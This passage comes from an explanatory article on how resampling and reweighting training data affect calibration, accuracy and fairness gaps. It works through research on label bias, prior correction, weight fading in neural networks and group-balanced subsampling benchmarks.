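Tree-based models can be an exception. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) trained random forests and boosted trees on five datasets and measured expected calibration error, the average difference between the predicted and actual share of positives across ten bands of predictions. The average error was 0.052 on the original data, 0.058 with class weights, 0.064 with repeated rows and 0.186 with undersampling. One likely reason is that a fully grown tree keeps splitting until the rows in each final branch share a label. Copying rows does not change that, but discarding rows changes where the branches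 fall. If so, repeating rows would also do little to close a fairness gap in such a model, because the shift in scores that narrows the gap is the same one that worsens calibration.

In Liu's most extreme case, a dataset with 34 positives in 2,417 rows, undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes the increase to the small training set of about fifty rows, because a separately drawn balanced sample of the same size gave an error of 0.397. But that sample had the same artificial base rate as the undersampled one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of sample size from the effect of the base rate.

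Most of this evidence concerns balancing outcomes to get better predictions. Resampling for fairness aims instead to narrow a gap between groups by moving one group's scores relative to another's, and the AUC does not need to improve. A cell-balanced sample also inflates everyone's scores, which reduces accuracy without serving that aim. In Zhao and Gordon's census data, a model that learned the exact odds in such a sample would predict a high income for any woman with a chance above 11% and any man with a chance above 31%. With an independence sample, which shifts the sexes relative to each other by the same amount, the thresholds would be 28% for women and 58% for men.

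### Correcting the scores

When resampling has changed only the base rate, a developer can reverse the distortion without retraining. Prior correction, the usual method, reweights the two possible outcomes:

corrected score = (score × r) ÷ (score × r + (1 − score) × s)

Here r is the real base rate divided by the base rate in the resampled data, and s is the real share of negatives divided by their share in the resampled data. On the logit scale, the correction subtracts the constant that resampling added.

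Whether the fairness gain survives depends on which base rate the developer uses for the correction. In the thousand-person example, the patients in group B with a true risk of 0.4 score 55% after cell-balancing. If the developer corrects with group B's own base rate, r is 0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7 and s is 0.65 ÷ 0.5 = 1.3, and the corrected score is 40%, their true risk. Those sixty patients fall back below the threshold, and overall accuracy returns to 70.2%. The hospital again flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other, so fully correcting each group removes the entire fairness gain.

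If the developer instead corrects everyone with the overall base rate of 47%, the same patients score 52%, and no decision changes. This correction removes the inflation that the groups share but keeps the shift between them. The scores are still not true probabilities within either group, and they can't be while the error rates stay equal, because Zhao and Gordon cite a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues that no imperfect model can be calibrated in each group and have equal error rates when base rates differ. A hospital that needs both can show clinicians the fully corrected probability and use the score corrected with the overall base rate to decide whether to call.

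Prior correction fails when resampling changes more than the base rate. When Liu applied it to boosted trees trained with SMOTE, the calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. On the census data it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu attributes this to artificial rows changing what the positives look like as well as how many there are. The low starting error on the census data also suggests that the trees had not learned most of the shift that the formula removes, and that subtracting it therefore added error.

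The alternative is to recalibrate on real data, by fitting a curve that turns the model's scores into the frequencies observed among people held out of training. In Liu's tests this reduced the average error of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021 or 0.025, depending on the curve. The AUC fell from 0.867 to about 0.847, erasing the small gain from SMOTE, partly because the procedure held back 30% of the training rows. In their simulations, van den Goorbergh and colleagues re-estimated only the intercept on the original training data, which brought it back almost to zero in nearly every case. However, Intharah and colleagues report that Carriero and colleagues (2025) found miscalibration in their simulations that recalibration could not fully repair. Fitting a separate recalibration curve for each group would also undo the fairness gain, for the same reason that the formula does.

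### One model for groups that need different rules

Even with equal base rates and perfectly calibrated scores, resampling can lower accuracy if the model is too simple to predict well for both groups. Suppose a college wants to predict which students will graduate, and half the students in each group do. The model can use test scores or school grades, but not both.

| Rule based on | Accuracy, group A (800 students) | Accuracy, group B (200 students) | Overall accuracy | Average with equal group weights |
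|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 80% | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Grades | 70% | 85% | 73% | 77.5% |

Training on the original data produces a rule based on test scores, which is more accurate for the population. In a cell-balanced sample the groups are the same size, so training produces a rule based on grades instead. Accuracy rises 25 points for group B and falls 10 points for group A, and overall accuracy falls from 76% to 73%. A shift in the logits doesn't cause this drop, since both base rates were already 50%. Using test scores for group A and grades for group B would be 81% accurate.

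Haider and Clifton, in *Unfair AI*, use a similar admissions example to argue that balanced data is not enough to make a model fair. They generated artificial data with two groups of the same size and the same base rate. One feature separated the outcomes well in the first group, and a different feature separated them less well in the second. At a base rate of 50%, the data was already balanced, with every combination of group and outcome equally common, but a naive Bayes model was 99.4% accurate for the first group and 84.4% for the second. At a base rate of 25%, even an algorithm that penalises dependence on group selected 25.0% of the first group and 21.4% of the second.

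More data does not always remove the conflict. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) compares the best single model that cannot see group membership with the best pair of separate models, judging each by the group it serves worse. Suppose two groups have the same mix of features, but people with a certain set of features have a 90% risk in one group and a 10% risk in the other. A shared model cannot tell the groups apart, so it has to give all these people the same score, however complex it is and however much data it is trained on. A score of 50% is off by 40 points for both groups, and any other score is further off for one of them.

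Wang and colleagues show that separate models help most in this situation, where the groups look alike but need different rules. If the groups' features differ a lot, a flexible model can learn one rule for the region where most of group A lies and another for group B's region, so separate models add less. A related theorem by Zhao and Gordon bounds the difference between two groups' error rates by the noise in their outcomes, the distance between their features and the disagreement between their best rules. In their census experiment, the heavier penalties made the predictions far less dependent on sex, but the difference in error rates stayed between 10.6 and 11.6 points, which they attribute to noise and to different best rules for men and women.

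Letting the model use group membership helps only if the model can use it in the right way. A logistic regression with a column for group can raise or lower a whole group's predicted scores, but it gives test scores the same coefficient for everyone. To let the coefficients differ by group, the developer would have to add columns that multiply test scores and grades by group, or train separate models. Wang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, separate models never do worse than a shared one. With limited data, the smaller group's model may overfit, as the separate models for Black patients in California probably did.

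## When does overall accuracy stay the same or rise?

If a model's risk estimates and threshold are right, resampling can only lower its accuracy, though the loss may be too small to notice even when many individual decisions change. If the training records misstate people's outcomes or misrepresent the population, resampling can make the model more accurate.

### Errors can move between groups without changing the total

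Ionescu and colleagues tested Kamiran and Calders's weights on simulated data in which every label was correct. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the people, and its members were less likely, equally likely or more likely than group B's to have the outcome. For each of the six conditions, the researchers generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people. They trained six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to a small neural network, on each dataset with and without the weights.

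The weights changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points for every classifier in every condition, but they changed how the errors were split between the groups. In one condition, group A was a 20% minority with a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% in group B. The share of group A's cases that the logistic regression missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the two groups' missed-case rates shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but 74% of that narrowing came from the increase in group A's rate.

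The published rates are detailed enough to count the errors that moved. In a population of 10,000, with 2,000 people in group A and 8,000 in group B, the changes would be roughly:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | +16 | −17 |
| False alarms | −14 | +17 |

Total errors rose by about two per 10,000 predictions. The changes nearly canceled because the weights only changed predictions for people close to the threshold. They lowered group A's logits by 0.26, so the model stopped flagging members whose true risk was between 50% and 56%. Slightly more than half of those people had the outcome, so for every 82 extra cases the model missed, it avoided about 72 false alarms. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, though a patient whose illness was missed would consider that error worse than a false alarm.

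Group A had the larger shift because it was smaller, so its base rate was further from the overall rate. When the higher-risk group was the majority instead, its missed-case rate rose by only 2.0 points.

The weights raised the missed-case rate for a higher-risk minority in all six classifiers, by between 3.9 and 6.2 points. In that condition, the decision tree had almost no gap without the weights and a 4.3-point gap with them. When the minority had a lower base rate than the majority, the same weights cut its missed-case rate by 11.2 points in the logistic regression.

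Ionescu and colleagues note that they studied only one weighting scheme, one threshold (0.5) and two groups, and that their other columns were unrelated to group, which is rarely true of real patients. They add that their base rates were close together and their models predicted very well, so few people were near the threshold. With a larger difference in base rates, the weights would change decisions for people whose risk is further from 50%, and accuracy would fall more.

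### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

So far, accuracy has meant agreement with correct labels. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) asked what happens when the training labels are skewed against one group and the developer cares only about accuracy on the true labels.

In this model, the best possible classifier selects the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both, with its errors spread evenly. The two groups therefore have the same true base rate. Group A's records are accurate, but some of group B's positives are either missing from the data, perhaps because good candidates had other options, or labeled negative, perhaps because a prejudiced manager scored them.

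In this example, 900 job candidates come from group B, half with strong CVs and half with weak ones. Two thirds of those with strong CVs would do the job well, and one third of those with weak CVs would. The most accurate rule accepts candidates with strong CVs and rejects the others, and it is right two thirds of the time. The table shows the number of candidates with positive and negative labels.

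| | Truth | Two thirds of positives missing | Half of positives mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong CV | 300 positive, 150 negative | 100, 150 | 150, 300 |
| Weak CV | 150 positive, 300 negative | 50, 300 | 75, 375 |
| Base rate | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Strong CV, positives weighted by 3 | | 300, 150 | 450, 300 |
| Weak CV, positives weighted by 3 | | 150, 300 | 225, 375 |

In both kinds of faulty record, negatives outnumber positives even among group B's strong candidates, so a model that can treat the groups differently will reject everyone in group B. Group A's base rate is 50%, so the developer weights group B's positives by 3 to match it. Positives then outnumber negatives among strong candidates but not among weak ones, so training finds the best rule again.

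The correction appears to reduce accuracy if the developer tests it on the same faulty records. Suppose group B is 20% of the candidates and half of its positives are mislabelled. When the model stops rejecting all of group B, overall accuracy falls from 68.3% to 65.0% measured against the records, but rises from 63.3% to 66.7% measured against the true labels.

Accuracy depends on how far resampling raises group B's base rate. Blum and Stangl raise it to group A's, because they trust group A's records. An independence sample moves both groups to the overall rate, which the faulty labels have lowered. For example, if both groups have a true base rate of 50% but half of group B's positives are mislabelled, group B's recorded rate is 25%. If the groups are the same size, the overall rate is then 37.5%, and a model trained on the independence sample would still reject group B's strong candidates.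 If group B is only 20% of the data, the overall rate is 45%, and the model would accept them.

### Which interventions recover the best classifier

Blum and Stangl proved that, given unlimited data, weighting recovers the best classifier when positives are missing or when they are mislabelled. It can fail when some positives are mislabelled and some negatives are missing. Suppose that 200 of 800 people in group B are true positives, that half of them are mislabelled, and that two thirds of the 600 negatives never entered the data. The data then contain 100 positive labels among 400 people. That is 25%, which matches both the true base rate and group A's rate, so the weights change nothing. But the true positives have as many negative labels as positive ones, so selecting them does not improve accuracy on the training data.

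A constraint on the model copes with more of these situations. Equal opportunity, which requires equal sensitivity in every group, recovers the best classifier in all of Blum and Stangl's settings as long as group B is not too large and the outcomes are not too noisy. When only positives are missing, the condition is:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

Here r is group B's share of the population, η is the error rate of the best classifier, and β is the chance that a positive from group B stays in the data. For the candidates with missing positives, η and β are both one third, so the constraint works whenever group B is less than three quarters of the population. It works because positives are lost at random, so those that remain are typical of all the positives and the best classifier still has equal sensitivity in the two groups. Under the constraint, a model that rejected everyone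 in group B would also have to reject everyone in group A, which would lower accuracy too much.

Equalized odds also works when positives are missing from the data, but not when they are mislabelled as negatives. In the mislabelled records, the best classifier accepts 300 of group B's 675 apparent negatives (44%), compared with a third of group A's. Equalized odds rules out this classifier because its specificity appears to differ between the groups.

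Weighting the data to equal base rates and requiring demographic parity can give different models. Weighting changes how much each label counts in training but does not restrict whom the model selects. A parity constraint leaves the labels alone and requires the model to select equal shares of each group's recorded candidates. When two thirds of group B's positives are missing, only 250 of its 600 recorded candidates (42%) have strong CVs, compared with 50% in group A. To meet the constraint, the model must accept some weak candidates from group B or reject some strong ones from group A, although the best rule would have satisfied parity in the real population.

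Mislabelling removes no one from the data, so strong candidates still make up half of each group and the best rule still satisfies the parity constraint. Blum and Stangl reject the constraint for mislabelled records too, but their argument against it does not apply in this case.

### When the sample is unrepresentative

Missing positives are one example of a broader problem, a training sample with different proportions from the deployment population. If the developer knows the real proportions, resampling can restore them:

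cell weight = cell's share of the population ÷ cell's share of the sample

Blum and Stangl's weight of 1/β for each remaining positive is this formula for a single cell, apart from a constant. They point out that this weight makes the average training loss an unbiased estimate of the loss in the real population.

Overall accuracy can rise when resampling matches the training data to the population's real proportions rather than to a chosen ideal. In the thousand-person hospital, balancing the cells lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.0%. If researchers had instead recruited equal numbers of patients from each cell, resampling their data to the hospital's real proportions would reverse that loss.

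Resampling a balanced training set to match the population would reopen the fairness gap that balancing had narrowed. Matching the population narrows a gap only if faulty sampling caused it, as when positive cases from a disadvantaged group are missing from the data.

The weights also assume that the people in the sample resemble the missing people in the same cell. If most of the suicides missing from a hospital's data were patients who had never seen a psychiatrist, repeating the records of patients who had seen one would not correct for their absence.

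### Tests with known errors

Researchers can test these predictions by deleting or relabeling rows in the training data, then checking how well the model does on unaltered test data. The evidence is only semi-synthetic, because the labels treated as true are the original ones, which may contain errors.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered training data in eight settings, including census, credit and chest X-ray data. They first deleted members of the disadvantaged group, regardless of outcome. Even when they deleted the whole group, the sensitivity gap between groups grew significantly in only two settings. Relabelling the group's positives as negatives did much more damage. On census income data, relabelling 20% of the women's positives widened the gap between men and women from 8 points to 21, while deleting 80% of the women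 widened it only to 9.

This fits the theory, because deleting positives and negatives at the same rate leaves a group's base rate unchanged, so there is no shift in the scores to correct. Enlarging a badly labelled group may backfire. With 20% of positives relabelled, the gap was smaller in six of the eight settings when the group was left out of training, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

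The damage also depends on whether the model can tell the groups apart. Ceccon and colleagues withheld the group column from their models. Where the other columns predicted group almost perfectly, relabelling every positive produced sensitivity gaps of 48 to 67 points, but where they predicted it poorly, the gap did not change significantly. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports a similar result for medical images. After the researchers mislabelled 25% of one group's positives, the model's performance on that group mostly recovered because it learned the right pattern from the other group's images, which leaves less for weights to correct.

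Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested the weights themselves on four real datasets and one synthetic one. Following Blum and Stangl's model, they used 100 combinations of missing positives and negatives and ten levels of mislabelling. Many fairness methods became less accurate and less fair as more data was missing or mislabelled, while Kamiran and Calders's weights stayed stable. However, a plain logistic regression was also stable and often had one of the lowest error rates. The results show that the weights are robust, but they are weak evidence that the weights make a model more accurate.

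Their theorem is also weaker than it sounds. It covers missing rows but not wrong labels. It bounds how far the weighted loss on damaged data can be from the real loss, and the bound depends on the ratio of the smallest cell to the largest. For the first imaginary hospital, whose smallest and largest cells are 20 and 760, the bound allows the weighted loss to be anywhere from 0.0002 to 152 times the real loss.

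Finite data weakens Blum and Stangl's guarantees as well. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated missing positives and trained a logistic regression with seven parameters under an equalized odds constraint. The model agreed with the best classifier on 84% of test cases with 300 training rows, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 rows, an unconstrained model did better if at most 20% of the minority's positives were missing. The constraint also failed when the groups' true base rates differed, because the best classifier then violated equalized odds.

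A more realistic test uses data with two sets of labels. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) trained models on records of 856 students, using people's guesses of the students' school results as labels. The real results were also known. They used ten fairness methods, one of which over- or undersamples groups. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses but more accurate when scored against the real results. The dataset is small, but its label errors are real rather than simulated.

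If a developer knows how the labels went wrong, modelling the errors directly may work better than any resampling. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) lets the developer state an assumption, such as that 10% of people in a poor neighbourhood who could repay a loan were refused anyway, and then trains a neural network to predict what the outcome would have been without that error. On synthetic data with known errors, this improved both fairness and accuracy on the correct labels. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) takes a similar approach to late diagnosis. In its simulations, 1.34 cases occurred in the underdiagnosed group for each one a standard model predicted. Modelling the delay lowered that ratio to 1.02.

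### Postpartum depression: one dataset, two verdicts

All of these tests rely on someone knowing the true answers, which hospital records rarely provide. Ionescu and colleagues illustrate the problem with postpartum depression. Clinicians are less likely to screen and treat mothers from racial and ethnic minorities for it, and researchers disagree about whether its true rate differs between groups.

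One condition in the simulation can stand in for such records. The recorded rate is 7% in the minority and 10% in the majority. After reweighting, the model flags 167 more of every 10,000 minority members. According to the records, 78 of them are cases and 89 are not.

If the records are complete, the minority really has a lower rate. The extra flags add 89 false alarms and catch 78 cases, so accuracy for the group falls by about 0.1 percentage points.

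If clinicians recorded only 70% of the minority's cases, its true rate is also 10%. The 78 recorded cases among the newly flagged would correspond to about 111 real ones, assuming every case had the same chance of being recorded. Only 56 of the new flags would be false alarms, and accuracy for the group would rise by about 0.55 percentage points.

Both versions have the same records, weights and flagged mothers, so a test on held-out records would show the same small loss of accuracy in each. Reweighting also lowers the majority's scores, and because the majority's records are complete in both versions, its missed-case rate rises by 2 points in both.

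A third possibility is that the minority's true rate is higher than the majority's and clinicians record it accurately. Reweighting then lowers their scores and the model misses more of the minority's cases, as in the simulation with a 13.5% base rate.

A sceptic can object that "the labels are biased" could excuse any loss of accuracy, and that the data alone cannot refute it. A recorded rate of 7% is the product of a true rate and a recording rate, and neither can be worked out from the recorded rate alone. Blum and Stangl assume that the true base rates are equal, but this is disputed for postpartum depression. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from data that accurately reflects real differences between groups. Adriaensen and colleagues found a mathematical version of the same problem. If a model has to learn the error rates and the classifier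 together, more than one answer fits the data equally well, and some of those answers are biased.

The same objection applies to a developer who assumes the labels are right. Either assumption needs evidence from outside the records, such as a screening questionnaire given to a random sample of mothers from every group. Adriaensen and colleagues note that a small subset with both kinds of label is enough to estimate the error rates.

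*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared recorded diagnoses with laboratory measurements that researchers took when people enrolled. Boosted-tree models trained on the diagnoses found about a quarter fewer unrecorded cases than models trained on the measurements. For anaemia, judging the models by later diagnoses instead of the measurements also changed which model performed best. Some of the missing diagnoses may have been deliberate, because a clinician can reasonably decide that a borderline value needs no diagnosis, and the data could not fully separate those cases from oversights.

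## Does resampling work for neural networks?

Resampling narrows a gap between groups by shifting the model's scores, and that shift depends on the model learning the odds in the resampled data. A large neural network can instead fit every training row, scoring each positive near 1 and each negative near 0. Weighting or repeating rows then hardly changes its predictions. Discarding rows still changes them, and on several standard tests, networks trained on a small balanced subset of the data have performed about as well on the worst-off group as networks trained with more elaborate methods.

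### Why weights fade

Suppose the training data has two cases on a line, a negative at 0 and a positive at 1, and a logistic regression has to place its decision boundary between them. Training adjusts where the boundary lies and how steeply the score rises across it. A steeper curve always brings both scores closer to their labels, so training keeps making the curve steeper. If the developer gives the positive case ten times the weight of the negative one, the best boundary for a steepness of *a* is about:

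boundary = 0.5 − ln(10) ÷ (2*a*)

The boundary would be at 0.5 without weights, but weighting moves it to 0.38 when the steepness is 10, 0.48 when it is 50 and 0.498 when it is 500. The weight adds a fixed 2.3 on the logit scale while the logits keep growing, so its effect shrinks. The effect of using ten copies of the positive case would shrink in the same way.

Soudry and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017 for linear models trained on data that a straight boundary can separate. The boundary settles at the maximum margin, the position farthest from the nearest cases on either side. That position depends on where the cases are, not on how often each one is counted.

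In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether the same thing happens in realistic networks. They trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 pictures of each, and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early on, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the share of new images that the network called dogs had no clear relation to the weights. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

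Mislabelling 5% of the training images made no meaningful difference, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. The effect of the weights also faded in BERT, a language model trained to recognise paraphrases, but only after more than 100 epochs with the most extreme weights. Developers typically train BERT on a new task for three or four epochs, so weights can still matter in ordinary use.

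A penalty on large coefficients restored some of the effect, probably because it keeps the curve from becoming ever steeper. In the two-case example, a penalty that held the steepness at 10 would keep the boundary at 0.38. But the size of the shift depends on both the penalty and the weights, and Byrd and Lipton point out that nobody knows how to choose a penalty that produces the intended shift. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect.

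Removing training images of one class changed the predictions, and weighting could not undo the change. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later formally explained how weighting affects training and performance on new data.

### Memorising the rare cases

The fading of weights does not explain why a network that fits every training image still fails on new images from a small cell. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues investigated this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), using CelebA, the celebrity photographs from Sagawa's 2019 study. They trained networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair, with weights that made the four combinations of hair colour and gender count equally. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of new images in its worst cell. The widest networks made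 no training errors and had a lower average error on new images, but misclassified more than 60% in the worst cell.

Their explanation is that training tends to find the solution that requires memorising the fewest rows. In one simulation, 3,000 rows had a label and a second attribute that matched it 90% of the time. The features for the attribute were clear, while those for the label were noisy. A network that used the attribute as a shortcut would have to memorise only the 300 rows where the two disagreed. Given the simulated noise, a network that used the label's features would misjudge about 16% of the rows and have to memorise about 480. The large networks used the shortcut. When the attribute matched the label only half the time, the shortcut would have required memorising 1,500 rows, and large networks did better on the worst cell than small ones.

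Copying the rare rows doesn't change this count, since a network that has memorised a row has memorised all its copies. Discarding common rows does change it, because it removes most of the rows for which the shortcut works. Sagawa and colleagues therefore cut every cell of CelebA to the size of the smallest, the 1,387 blond men. This kept 5,548 of the 162,770 training images, or 3.4%. A large network trained on them had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-cell error of 15.1%, compared with 11.3% and 25.6% for a small network trained on all the images with weights.

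Neither network was very accurate on average. The 2019 network, which had a different design and used all the images without balancing them, had an average error of only 5.2%.

### Four benchmarks, seven methods

Researchers usually test these methods on CelebA and three other datasets. Waterbirds has pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most water birds on water and most land birds on land. MultiNLI has pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" are more common in the contradictions. CivilComments has online comments to classify as toxic or not, and toxic comments are more likely to mention a gender, race, religion or sexual orientation.

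Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared seven methods on all four datasets in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Two of the methods are more complex than simple balancing. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then trains again with many copies of the rows it got wrong. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the weights throughout training so that the cells with the highest loss count most. Balanced batches draw rows so that classes or cells appear equally often in each small batch, while subsampling discards rows once, before training. The table shows accuracy in the worst cell, in percent, averaged over five runs.

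| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Class-balanced batches | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Cell-balanced batches | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Cell subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

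Cell subsampling beat ordinary training on every dataset, by between 1.3 and 10.5 points. It also matched group DRO, within the variation between runs, on everything except MultiNLI. It did this with very little data:

| Dataset | Training rows | Rows in the smallest cell | Rows kept by cell subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 5,548 (3.4%) |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 224 (4.7%) |
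| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 9,126 (4.4%) |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 12,731 | 50,924 (18.9%) |

The smaller datasets also made training much faster. The median epoch took 5 minutes with cell subsampling and 39 with ordinary training.

On MultiNLI, the discarded rows were more useful. Only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a network gains little from the shortcut and has to learn what the sentences mean. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that with such a mild shortcut, losing most of the data cancels the benefit of balancing.

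### Tuning matters as much as balancing

Ordinary training classified 79.7% of CelebA's worst cell correctly in this comparison, but only 41.1% in Sagawa's 2019 study. Much of the difference probably comes from tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, including strong penalties on large coefficients, and kept the combination and stopping point with the best worst-cell accuracy on validation data. This selection requires group labels for the validation data, even when the training method doesn't use them.

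They then removed these advantages. The table shows worst-cell accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, first with full tuning, then with settings chosen by average accuracy, and finally with a weak penalty and no early stopping.

| | Ordinary training | Cell-balanced batches | Cell subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tuning | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |
| Settings chosen by average accuracy | 57.9 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 65.6 |
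| Weak penalty, no early stopping | 64.1 | 66.4 | 77.3 | 70.2 |

Ordinary training with settings chosen by worst-cell accuracy (73.5%) did better than cell subsampling with settings chosen by average accuracy (68.4%). A developer who can get only a few group labels should therefore label the validation data first.

Long training hurt balanced batches much more than it hurt subsampling. Stopping early works partly because it makes balanced batches a kind of subsampling. In one epoch of cell-balanced batches on CelebA, each blond man would appear about 29 times, but only about 43% of the 71,629 non-blond women would appear at all. Later epochs gradually add the rest and give the network more time to memorise the blond men.

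### The cost in average accuracy

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, report overall and worst-group accuracy. They trained a network on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on a cell-balanced subsample.

| | Average accuracy | Worst-cell accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, all the data | 95% | 36% |
| CelebA, last layer retrained | 91% | 83% |
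| Waterbirds, all the data | 89% | 63% |
| Waterbirds, last layer retrained | 93% | 88% |

On CelebA, retraining on a balanced subsample raised accuracy for the worst-performing group by 47 percentage points but lowered average accuracy by 4. Only 180 of the 19,962 test images show blond men. If blond men were the worst-performing group before retraining, the network now classifies at least 85 more of their images correctly, but about 800 fewer images overall. Part of this loss probably occurs because the network overestimates how likely people are to be blond, since blond people make up 15% of the photographs but half of the balanced subsample.

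On Waterbirds, average accuracy rose as well. About 95% of the training birds are on their usual background, but only half of the test birds are, so the balanced subsample resembles the test set more closely than the original data did. Balancing lowered overall accuracy on CelebA because its test set resembles its training data, and a hospital whose patients resemble its past records is in the same position.

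### Why discarding data can help

Memorisation is one explanation for why subsampling works. Chaudhuri and colleagues add a geometric explanation, based on the most extreme cases in each class. A larger sample usually contains more extreme values, and the maximum-margin boundary depends only on the cases nearest to it.

Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 negatives from a bell curve centred at −5 and 100 positives from one centred at 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the rightmost negative will be about 3.9 above its centre, at −1.1, and the leftmost positive about 2.5 below its centre, at 2.5. The boundary halfway between them is at about 0.7, although 0 would be fairest. New positives will fall on the wrong side about 26 times as often as they would with a boundary at 0, though such errors are very rare in either case. If the developer keeps only 100 negatives, the two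 extremes are equally far from their centres on average, and the boundary returns to about 0.

If the feature values had a hard limit, as in a uniform distribution, large and small samples would have nearly the same extremes and discarding data would not help. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the main features their network extracted from Waterbirds had tails. Their proofs cover only linear classifiers on separable data, so the tails may be only part of the reason subsampling works in deep networks.

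Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, asked whether a cleverer method could use the discarded rows. They considered a training set with many rows from one group and few from another, and a test population with equal numbers of each. They proved that for every method there is some problem on which its error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least:

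1 ÷ (600 × cube root of the number of minority rows)

The formula does not include the number of majority rows, so adding more of them would not lower this minimum. Halving it would take eight times as many minority rows. A simple method trained on the undersampled data reaches the same cube-root rate, so in this sense no method can do much better than undersampling.

The result has two exceptions. When both groups follow the same rule and their features overlap heavily, the majority's data also teaches the model about the minority. A method can also do better by using known structure in the data. Group DRO's nine-point lead on MultiNLI shows that real data is not always the worst case. The theorem also assumes a population with equal numbers from each group, so it does not show that discarding data is harmless to overall accuracy when one group is 5% of the population.

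### When balanced batches fail

A developer without group labels can still balance the training data by outcome. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, using networks pretrained on large, general image or text datasets, as most developers now do. They compared class weights, class-balanced batches and class subsampling, and trained until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. On CelebA this took about three times as many steps as usual.

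On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-cell accuracy under class weights and class-balanced batches fell sharply during training until it was no better than without balancing. The researchers attribute this to overfitting on the smallest cell of the rare class. In CelebA, class-balanced batches show each blond photograph almost six times as often as each non-blond photograph, so a network has many more chances to memorise the blond men. Idrissi and colleagues had found that class-balanced batches performed well, but they had chosen the best stopping point.

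Class subsampling avoids repeating examples, but whether it helps depends on which classes contain small cells. In CelebA, the small cell is blond men, who are in the rare class. Subsampling keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%, and worst-cell accuracy improves. Waterbirds also has a small cell in the common class, the 184 land birds on water. Subsampling cuts the number of land birds by a factor of 3.3, leaving about 56 in that cell, and worst-cell accuracy falls.

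As a compromise, LaBonte and colleagues propose discarding some of the common class, for instance until it is two or three times the size of the rare one, and then drawing balanced batches from what remains. This was the best class-balancing method on Waterbirds (81.1% accuracy in the worst cell) and CivilComments (77.6%), while plain class subsampling remained the best on CelebA (74.1%). Choosing between the methods by accuracy in the worst class, which needs no group labels, led to the same choice on all three datasets as choosing by accuracy in the worst cell. Group labels were therefore less essential for this decision than the earlier ablations suggest.

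Their results also limit Sagawa's finding that larger networks do worse on small cells. With a suitable balancing method, enlarging pretrained networks from 3.4 million parameters to about 100 million generally raised worst-cell accuracy, by up to 12 points for networks that fitted all the training data and by up to 40 for those that did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, enlarging the networks either made no difference to worst-cell accuracy or lowered it.

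### Levelling down

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-served group gains or because the better-served group loses. Philosophers and lawyers call the second outcome levelling down. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested fairness methods on CelebA, with men and women as the groups. The methods included oversampling, adversarial training and a penalty on the fairness gap. All of these lowered accuracy for both groups, and the measured gaps narrowed because the better-served group lost more.

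The researchers explain this by splitting a model's error into three parts: noise in the labels, bias (error that remains because the model cannot fit the data) and variance (error that appears only on new cases). In a simple model, noise and bias dominate. They show up in training, where a fairness method can move them from one group to another. In a network that fits every image, the gap in training is already zero, so a method that equalises training errors has nothing to correct. The gap on new images comes from the variance:

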